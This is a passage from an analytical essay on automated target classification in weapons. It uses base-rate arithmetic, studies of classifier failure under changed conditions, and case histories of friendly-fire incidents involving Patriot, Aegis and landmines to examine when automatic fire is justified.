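
The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which combines what a test shows with how common the thing was to begin with. If b is the base rate, d the share of targets the classifier detects, and f the false-positive rate (the share of non-targets that it wrongly labels as targets), then the chance p that a flagged object is a target is

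p = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

On the open road, the share of vehicles classified as targets that really are targets is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 49%. The classifier's error rates are the same as before, but there are so many harmless vehicles that the 1% it misclassifies slightly outnumber the targets it correctly identifies.

Overall accuracy, the figure people quote most often, does not show this. The classifier labels 99% of vehicles correctly on the open road (9,896 of 10,000), where half its flags are wrong, but only 97% on the closed road. A classifier that never flagged anything would also score 99% on the open road.

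A neural network's score for its label can mislead in a similar way. If engineers trained the network on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, a score of 0.99 may be about right for a road where half the vehicles are targets. Someone has to correct the score for a road where only one vehicle in a hundred is a target.

### When a shot is worth the risk

Whether 99% or 49% is good enough depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The choice is easy if the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, but an uncertain bank also needs judgment to work out how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad it would be to let a fraud through.

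For a weapon, let B be the benefit of a correct shot compared with holding fire, and C the cost of a wrong one. A shot at a flagged object is correct with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so its average value is pB − (1 − p)C. Firing is better than holding fire when this is above zero, which happens when

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. If a wrong shot is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good (B = 1, C = 19), the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. The closed road, at 99%, is above the threshold, and each shot there is worth about 0.8 on average. The open road is below it, with an average loss of about 9 per shot.

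The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, which can vary greatly with the situation. A ship's crew who expect a missile to kill them put a very high value on a correct shot. If B were 19 and C were 1, the threshold would fall to 5%, and even the open-road case would exceed it. This helps explain why navies have accepted guns with such crude classifiers. When airliners are nearby, C rises enormously, and the threshold rises with it. The threshold also rises if the weapon has time for a second look, because firing immediately then gains less over holding fire, which lowers B.

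Many people will object to putting a number on C, and the objection has some merit. A positive result from the formula doesn't make it legal to attack someone who is probably a civilian. In case of doubt, international law presumes that a person is a civilian, and the ICRC argues that legal assessments of this kind can't be reduced to numerical values. The formula is best treated as a minimum requirement. A shot that fails it isn't worth taking even by the user's own valuation, and the law may still forbid a shot that passes.

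Any weapon that fires on a classifier's output does so at some level of certainty. That level implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong shot and the benefit of a correct one, even if officers refuse to choose a ratio or never think about it. For example, a threshold of 80% implies that a wrong shot is four times as bad as a correct one is good.

The formula also has a technical weakness because it treats each shot separately. A thousand weapons running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day, and one wrong shot can start a wider fight. Both are reasons to set C higher than the damage from a single error.

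### How rules can replace accuracy

On the open road, the classifier flags 95 targets and 99 other vehicles. Reaching the 95% threshold requires cutting those 99 false positives to 5.

Engineers could try to raise the share of flagged vehicles that are targets to 95% by improving the classifier. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000 with no loss of detection, and demonstrating such a low rate takes thousands of trials. The other way is to reduce harmless traffic. If checkpoints and a curfew keep away all but 500 of the 9,900 harmless vehicles, 100 of the remaining 600 are targets, a base rate of 1 in 6. The original classifier then flags 95 targets and 5 other vehicles, reaching the same 95% as a classifier with a false-positive rate twenty times lower would in unrestricted traffic.

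*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's procedure for choosing targets as a series of filters. Political leaders decide which kinds of target the staff may consider. The staff check the quality of the intelligence and whether each candidate is a lawful target, and put protected places on a no-strike list. Just before an attack, troops must make a "positive identification", confirming that the object in front of them is the chosen target. Each earlier filter removes non-targets, which raises the base rate of real targets at the final check.

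These rules help only if they remove the objects that the classifier often mistakes for targets. A false-positive rate of 1% is an average across object types, and the classifier in the example might almost never flag a bus but often flag a tracked excavator. Banning buses would then raise the base rate of targets but leave nearly all the false positives. The rules also work only while people know about them and obey them. A family fleeing at night may not have heard about the curfew, and the weapon will keep firing at the same score as if one vehicle in six were still a target.

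The arithmetic makes Lindsay's claim about reliability precise, but a sufficiently good classifier could likewise make up for poor rules. Bayes' rule therefore can't show which of the two contributes more to reliability in practice.

### Judgment fixed before the weapon is switched on

When classification triggers firing automatically, people make their judgments before activation, by setting the type of target, the area, the time window and the threshold for firing. The first three largely determine the base rate, which is the share of detected objects that are real targets. The manufacturer may have chosen the threshold.

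The ICRC concludes that when users activate a weapon, they must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. It considers this possible only under strict limits on the type of target and the surroundings. Time matters on the road because once the enemy column has passed, almost nothing there is a target, and practically everything the system flags is a false positive.

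Sari thinks users can't complete the assessment at activation. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and he divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which individual person or object it is. An officer can decide in advance that enemy armoured vehicles are lawful targets, but can't confirm in advance that a particular vehicle the weapon later encounters is one of them. Sari therefore concludes that the duty continues after activation and that the machine must do part of the work. The two positions differ on whether software may perform part of a legal duty, but under both, the classifier's quality matters legally as well as technically.

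An operator with a veto could in principle stop wrong shots that the advance choices didn't prevent. To meet the threshold on the open road, though, the operator would have to stop about 95% of the wrong shots and none of the correct ones. That requires information the classifier didn't use, such as clear video or a radio call from a patrol. An operator who sees only the word "target" on a screen has no basis for deciding which shots to stop, and stopping them at random leaves the proportion of wrong ones unchanged.

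If the weapon fires before the operator can react, the veto cannot stop that shot, and the figure on the open road stays at 49%. The operator may still prevent the next shot by switching the weapon off, which is useful if the weapon fires repeatedly. The ICRC therefore asks for both "timely intervention" and a means of deactivation.

### What happens to accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

The examples so far have used fixed error rates for the classifier. In practice, these rates come from tests, and they change when the weapon meets conditions the tests didn't cover. On the closed road, the false-positive rate could rise from 1% to 5% before a flagged vehicle had less than a 95% chance of being a target. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, detection could fall from 95% to 19% before the same happened. A weapon that misses most targets gives little protection, but the case for automatic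 fire fails after a much smaller change in the false-positive rate, 4 percentage points compared with 76 for detection.

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, report both kinds of error in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* They trained software to find drones in thermal video from three public collections and tested it on footage not used in training. In the largest collection, the most sensitive version found only about 58% of the drones, and 37% of its flags were wrong. A less sensitive version missed 54% of the drones, but only 3% of its flags were wrong. If 95% of flags had to be correct, the less sensitive version would pass and the most sensitive one would not.

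Results for the cautious version depended heavily on what was behind the drone.

| Background | Drones missed | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 22% | 3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2% |
| Jungle | 58% | 1% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2% |

Against most difficult backgrounds, the software missed drones but raised few false alarms. It raised many against buildings, partly because it mistook aircraft for drones, and buildings were the only background against which it failed to meet a 95% threshold. The results over water and open sky are consistent with the long record of automatic guns at sea.

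Software that Lenhard and colleagues trained on one collection of footage sometimes performed far worse on another. On the largest collection, wrong flags rose from 3% for software trained on similar footage to as much as 76% for software trained elsewhere. In one pairing of training and test collections, the software missed 99.9% of the drones. The choice of training footage affected performance more than the choice of model, which is consistent with Lindsay's emphasis on data.

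These figures may understate how well a real system would perform, because they count single frames, and a system that follows an object for several seconds gets many chances to find it. They may also overstate it, because the largest collection has about one drone per frame. A real sky is empty of drones nearly all the time, so a larger share of a sensor's flags would be wrong.

Radar images suggest why accuracy drops so sharply. For more than 25 years researchers have relied on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which neural networks now score about 99%. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argues that such scores don't show the problem is solved, because the images were taken in ideal conditions. Its team spent a year and a half building a harder set, using radar on drones to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings, from bare soil to city streets.

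Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used the new set to test what the networks were recognising. He blanked out the vehicle in every picture and trained a network on what was left, repeating each test three times. The network still identified the missing vehicle 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, because it had learned which backgrounds went with which vehicles.

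That shortcut fails when the background changes. Shaya trained the network on two simple kinds of scene and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8% on new pictures of the training scenes and 22.8% on the unfamiliar scenes. Worryingly, testing only on the training scenes would not have revealed the problem. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the unfamiliar scenes to 30.8%, so the surroundings had been misleading the network. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%. Choosing among 40 civilian vehicles is harder than telling an armoured vehicle from a lorry, so a weapon's classifier would probably lose less accuracy.

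A smaller study of military vehicles had a similar result. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both correct labels and correct positions. The detector scored 86.6 on 190 photographs of ordinary vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Adding pictures with artificial camouflage to the training set raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss.

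In *Beyond Benchmarks*, another TNO team (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The model labelled 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and only 45% in the third, and video quality accounted for much of the difference. The sample is small, and nobody had adapted the model to the task. Still, an officer who had seen only the results from the first two videos would have had no reason to expect the result from the third. Alblas and colleagues point out that engineers can work through the ways a rule-based system might fail, but can only test a vision model on a sample of the practically unlimited range of possible images.

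Some changes of conditions do less damage. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) tested software for civilian traffic on 311 images from an unfamiliar source. The software scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on three of the four main vehicle types. Its score on minivans fell from 0.91 to 0.72, mostly because it left more of them unlabelled. It gives no label when its confidence is below a set level, and the share of minivans without a label rose from 2.4% to 25%. In a weapon, giving no label would mean holding fire, which is much safer than acting on a wrong label.

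The software's confidence must drop when it should, and "don't know" must be a possible answer. Shaya's network always had to name one of its 40 vehicles. In one experiment, he trained it on steep-angle pictures of most vehicles, but for the rest he used only pictures taken from 45 degrees lower. When he tested it at the steep angle, it correctly identified 9.0% of the pictures of the vehicles it hadn't seen from there and mistook 89.5% for vehicles it had. It did better on the same vehicles, at 22.4%, when he trained it without steep-angle pictures of any vehicle.

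As a remedy, Shaya proposes a rule that does not require a better network. The system already has the angle of each picture, so it can compare that angle with the closest one among its examples of each candidate vehicle and pass the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. A weapon that links classification directly to firing has no analyst, so it would have to hold fire, leaving its users undefended against vehicles seen from any angle at which nobody had collected pictures.

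## Air and missile defence

Navies and air defence units have the longest record of letting an automatic classification trigger fire, with both successes and mistakes. In some of the worst mistakes, however, a person decided to fire based on data that was incomplete or that the crew had misread.

### How four systems divide the work

The Phalanx gun defends only the last couple of kilometres around a ship, but in automatic mode it can still fire at the wrong target. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses enemy radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The US Army later mounted the same type of gun on land to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar bombs. The Army reportedly required an operator to confirm each target because friendly helicopters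 flew in the same airspace.

On American cruisers and destroyers, the Aegis system connects a long-range radar and computers to missiles that reach much further than a gun. It keeps a track, a running record of position and movement, for each object it detects. Aegis can recommend shots for a person to order. Crews can also set conditions in advance, such as a speed, a heading and an area, and let Aegis fire at any track that meets them. A captain can tighten these conditions near an airport and loosen them in open ocean. According to public accounts, once the captain enables Auto-Special, the most automatic setting, nobody makes a further decision on each target, though the crew can still block launches.

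Patriot crews sit in a control station and see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the US Army psychologist John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American defence system against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's computer ran the battle once someone had authorised it to start, which made sense for a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, where mistakes are much easier to make. Its automatic mode also gives operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

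The Army's first instructions to Patriot crews, in 1984, were not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses. He thinks the Army was too pleased with Patriot after the war and began to trust automatic mode more than it deserved.

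Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, also predicts where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. People must decide beforehand which places on its map are worth defending. Public accounts differ on whether a soldier must approve every interceptor launch or the battery can also fire by itself. In March 2018, Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors in response to machine-gun fire from Gaza. The Israeli military blamed settings that made the system too sensitive. This false positive was expensive but tolerable, because no aircraft was in the interceptors' path.

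### Why automatic fire goes furthest here

People in the Israeli towns closest to Gaza have about 15 seconds to reach shelter after a rocket alarm. A crew that discussed each rocket in a large salvo would run out of time. Hawley is quite pessimistic about automation but accepts that mass missile attacks can require it, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a defence to fail.

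The small number of target types makes the labels more reliable. A ballistic missile follows an arc largely determined by physics, unlike the path of any airliner. Cruise missiles and drones fly much more like aircraft, so a classifier's success against ballistic missiles is a poor guide to how well it will handle these other weapons.

Most of the targets are also uncrewed. A missile can't surrender or be wounded, so these systems seldom have to make the legal distinctions that sensors handle worst. This helps explain why American policy gives such defences a lighter review. The danger to people comes mainly from falling debris and from false positives, some of which are aircraft carrying crews or passengers.

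Air forces try to prevent false positives by controlling the airspace. They publish routes, heights and speeds for friendly aircraft, close some areas to civilian traffic, and tell air defence units who will be flying where. This leaves fewer harmless objects to classify and gives crews a reason to doubt a hostile label on an aircraft that is where a friendly one should be.

Air defence systems also rely on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded query. In the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft used several versions at once, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the unit on the ground may lack the right codes. If one in a hundred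 friendly flights didn't reply, a campaign with 41,000 friendly flights would have about 410 silent ones, far more than a few dozen enemy missiles.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days during the 2003 Iraq war, and nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

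Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calculated that these were 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. Measured against 41,000 flights, the error rate was about 1 in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test. Real targets were so rare that even very rare errors made up a large share of the engagements.

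On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors identified by the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

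One factor in Patriot's shooting down of the Tornado was the classification rule. The criteria in Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. A better radar would not have corrected the error, which lay in the choice of what to look for.

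IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that did not show up in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. A Mode 1 reply might have helped too, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

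The battery also lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Defense Science Board described such isolation as a general problem, writing that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

Training made the crew less likely to question the label. It taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their exercises focused on generic threats and gave little practice at recognising false alarms. The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley put the time at less than 10 seconds. If he is right, the crew had almost no chance of catching the mistake, and the failures before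 that night matter much more.

The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. These did not protect it because the people who wrote the airspace control procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within the existing rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it criticised those rules for allowing a launch on the basis of a label and a silent transponder.

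It is unclear whether the system's classification of the target automatically triggered the launch in this engagement. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while the Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operation "largely automatic". If someone approved the shot, they had little information beyond what the computer had already used.

Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

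Commanders had meanwhile told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which was supposed to give people time for a second look by letting the computers stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. By Hawley's account, radar interference on 2 April created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

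In this engagement, automatic classification was clearly linked to automatic launch. Commanders had broken that link by holding the launchers back, and the officer unintentionally restored it.

The official investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary didn't identify the procedures. It came out more than 20 months after the shootdown, according to a *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database. Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he opposed a reprimand for the officer. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the British findings on training support him.

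| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Interference created a false missile track |
| IFF | The transponder failed, and the battery lacked one set of codes | No clear role, since the false track was not the aircraft |
| Crew training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the label | The officer did not realise that readying launchers would fire them |
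| Links to other units | Missing equipment cut the battery off from the wider picture | Headquarters and batteries did not share an understanding of the mode |

### What the Army changed, and whether it worked

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Hawley thought the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, because approval could take longer than an incoming missile's flight. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

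This fits the version of Lindsay's claim that concerns permission, because commanders withdrew permission for automatic fire once they lost confidence in the data and the crews. The years before 2003 fit it less well. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but the Army was mistakenly confident in the system and gave automatic mode a larger role, mainly because ballistic missiles were fast and the 1991 war had seemed to go well.

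The slower changes were to software, command and training. Soon after the war, the Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to track everything else in the air, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4 earlier, since exercises had repeatedly shown that it performed poorly.

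The Army upgraded the software and added a fire coordination centre at battalion level, so that firing decisions would no longer depend on two people in a van. Hawley's team watched soldiers prepare for a trial of these changes in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. During the trial, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the dropped tracks and lost connections that lead to them, remained "all-too-frequent".

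The best public evidence on whether the early reforms worked is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out that better institutions would help, because training had barely improved. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators of the upgraded Patriot needed more training than the Army's standard provided. The formal request to release the software still barely addressed these problems.

By 2017 there had been some progress, with instructors using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question a label. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before becoming experts, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes another Army project, which built and validated a desktop program that gives less experienced crews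 practice with complex cases. Congress had asked for test results verifying the fixes and for yearly updates until the Army solved the problem.

There is no well-known case of an American Patriot unit shooting down a friendly aircraft between the 2003 war and Hawley's 2017 paper. This is weak evidence that crews or software improved, because Patriot units rarely fired in skies as crowded as those of 2003, and the Air Force's restrictions could have prevented shootdowns on their own.

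### Two cruisers, 36 years apart

The danger remains when a person makes the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's captain ordered two missiles fired at the airliner, and they killed all 290 people aboard.

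The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed an airliner climbing steadily along its air route and sending a civilian IFF code. Sailors in the control room believed it was an F-14 fighter. One had reported a military IFF code, probably because his equipment was still picking up replies from an aircraft at the airport. Others called out that the approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain, who had heard no answer to his radio warnings, accepted their reports.

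The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and suggested that stress and expectation had led the crew to distort what they saw. The displays probably contributed too, because altitude appeared as a number on a small screen and a sailor had to compare several readings to tell a climb from a descent. Later analysts found that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

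In an automatic mode, Aegis might not have fired on the airliner, since it had the right altitude and code, but that would have depended on the conditions the crew had set beforehand. If they had configured it to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran, the accurate altitude would have made no difference.

On 22 December 2024, local time, another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake. USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the carrier's strike group earlier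 that night. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Investigators attributed the decision to the captain and called it "neither responsible nor prudent", so this was not a case of coupling. But the decision followed the same kinds of failure as in 2003. The ship's IFF had broken down intermittently, but the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working, TWZ reported. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having equipment trouble.

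According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets they fired at were labelled "unknown". Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew had fired the first two missiles within about a minute, so an order after that could only have protected other aircraft.

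The Gettysburg was the strike group's air defence commander, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the failure to too little shared training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. This summary omits the IFF and Link 16 faults that are prominent in the full investigation, which makes the failure look almost entirely human.

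The Gettysburg had much better sensors and networking than the Vincennes, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out. If hardware were the main limit on reliability, misidentifying an aircraft should have become less likely. Two incidents can't establish a trend, particularly as ships in the Red Sea had stopped many real attacks. But Lindsay's emphasis on data fits the Gettysburg incident well, because much of the data that would have identified the jets never reached the people who needed it.

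The Navy has since found that the IFF problem affected other ships as well. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. These are sensible responses to the causes investigators identified, but the Navy has not published results showing that crews now make fewer identification errors.

### Other friendly-fire losses since 2024

Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot in August 2024 while defending against a large Russian missile and drone attack. A Ukrainian member of parliament said a Patriot had shot the jet down, but the air force did not confirm this. Without a published inquiry, it would be wrong to count the loss as a Patriot failure.

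Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the incident who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, although the term "air defences" suggests a missile battery. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reports congressional research figures that attribute three of the four F-15Es lost in the campaign to friendly fire, and says there was still no full public explanation of the misidentification. If a fighter pilot fired the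 missiles, this was probably another mistaken human decision.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what the military called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026; see also Scripps News, *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*, 2026). The military has not yet explained how the other aircraft chose its target or what part software played.

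Including the jet that the Gettysburg hit, the United States has lost five aircraft to confirmed friendly fire in two years. Nobody has shown that linking automatic classification to automatic fire caused any of these losses. That doesn't prove automatic modes are safer, because crews may use them much less often when friendly aircraft are nearby, and armed forces rarely publish how often crews use them.

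### Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine has added interceptor drones to its air defences. They chase and ram other drones, especially the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. An interceptor typically costs a few thousand dollars, far less than a Patriot missile, so Ukraine can afford to have some miss.

With the interceptor drones that Ukrainian units made common in 2025, radar operators direct a pilot towards the target. The pilot flies the interceptor by video, finds the Shahed on the screen and decides to attack it. Some models then guide themselves for the final few hundred metres. Because a person has chosen the individual target, this does not link automatic classification to automatic lethal action.

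Several conditions favour further automation. The targets are uncrewed, Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights since February 2022, and a wrong shot will usually waste only a cheap drone. When hundreds of Shaheds attack in one night, there can also be too few trained pilots to intercept them. But Ukraine flies many drones of its own, often without IFF, and sends helicopters and aeroplanes into the same airspace to hunt Shaheds. An interceptor that attacked anything resembling a drone could destroy friendly drones, or kill the crew of a light aeroplane it mistook for a Shahed.

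There is usually also enough time for a person to pilot an interceptor drone. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so one that radar detects 30 kilometres away takes about 10 minutes to arrive. The crew of a Phalanx may have six seconds to respond. Jamming and the shortage of pilots are stronger reasons to automate interceptor drones than the speed of each attack, though Russia's faster, jet-powered Shaheds leave the pilot less time.

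## Mines, radar-seeking munitions and sentry guns

Air defence crews can switch their weapons off, but nobody can switch off a landmine once soldiers have buried it and moved on. The mine's classifier is also among the crudest. A typical antipersonnel mine explodes when enough weight presses on it. That sensor can't distinguish a soldier from a child carrying water, so the mine's accuracy depends almost entirely on who walks there.

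During a battle, most of the people crossing a minefield may be enemy soldiers. Twenty years later that base rate has fallen almost to zero, because nearly everyone crossing is a civilian, but the mines still fire at the same pressure.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84% were civilians, and half of those were children. Even if all the other casualties were legitimate targets, they made up only about one in six. This estimate is rough because the count includes shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired, and armies often conceal their own losses.

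### Narrower triggers at sea

The oldest naval mines explode when a hull touches them. Later types use magnetic, acoustic or water-pressure sensors, and some combine these sensors so that fewer kinds of vessel set off the mine.

Some mines release a torpedo. The American Captor, which entered service in 1979, listened for submarines and was supposed to ignore surface ships, such as ferries. Its torpedo could chase a submarine well beyond the mine's position, so a navy using such mines has to keep its own submarines away. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, groups these mines with missiles and torpedoes.

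A 1907 Hague convention set rules for contact mines at sea. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, navies must warn shipping as soon as military needs allow, and each side must remove its own mines after the war. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by laying mines near Nicaraguan ports without warning shipping. Such warnings help keep civilian ships away from mines, just as a curfew helps keep civilians off a road watched by an automatic weapon.

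### Fences, maps and expiry dates

The main rules that restrict land mines without banning them are in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments strengthened the protocol in 1996. It requires armies to record where they lay mines. Antipersonnel mines must either be inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, or destroy themselves after a set time, with a backup that deactivates any that fail to.

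Of the mines that need a self-destruct timer, at least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 of them, up to 1,000 could remain intact after a month, but no more than 10 should still work after four months. Deactivated mines would still contain explosives that somebody has to clear.

None of this improves the sensor. The fence keeps civilians out, and the timer ends the weapon's life before they return.

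The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and requires its members to destroy their stocks and clear mined land. It defines these as mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. A similar explosive charge remains legal if a watching soldier triggers it, so the treaty bans the automatic link between detecting a person and detonating, rather than the explosive itself. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines or mines at sea.

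Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999, when the treaty took effect, to about nine a day in 2013. The ends of several wars contributed to that fall, so the treaty doesn't account for all of it. But clearance is hard to explain without the treaty, and Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's research arm, reports that 31 member countries have finished clearing their territory.

By 2024 the figure was back up to 17 a day, according to the mine clearance charity MAG (2025), and in 2025 it was 19. The two countries with the most casualties in 2025 had never joined the treaty. Myanmar had 1,891, in a civil war in which both the army and its opponents lay mines. Syria had 1,602, up by more than half in a year, largely because civilians went home after the Assad government fell and more of them walked near explosives that were already in the ground. Armed groups often make improvised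 mines, and few of these groups are likely to leave usable maps. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties worldwide in 2024, more than any other type of device in MAG's account.

Mine clearance is slow. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) gives totals for 2025 of 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed. If all the mines came from that land, it held about one for every 1,400 square metres.

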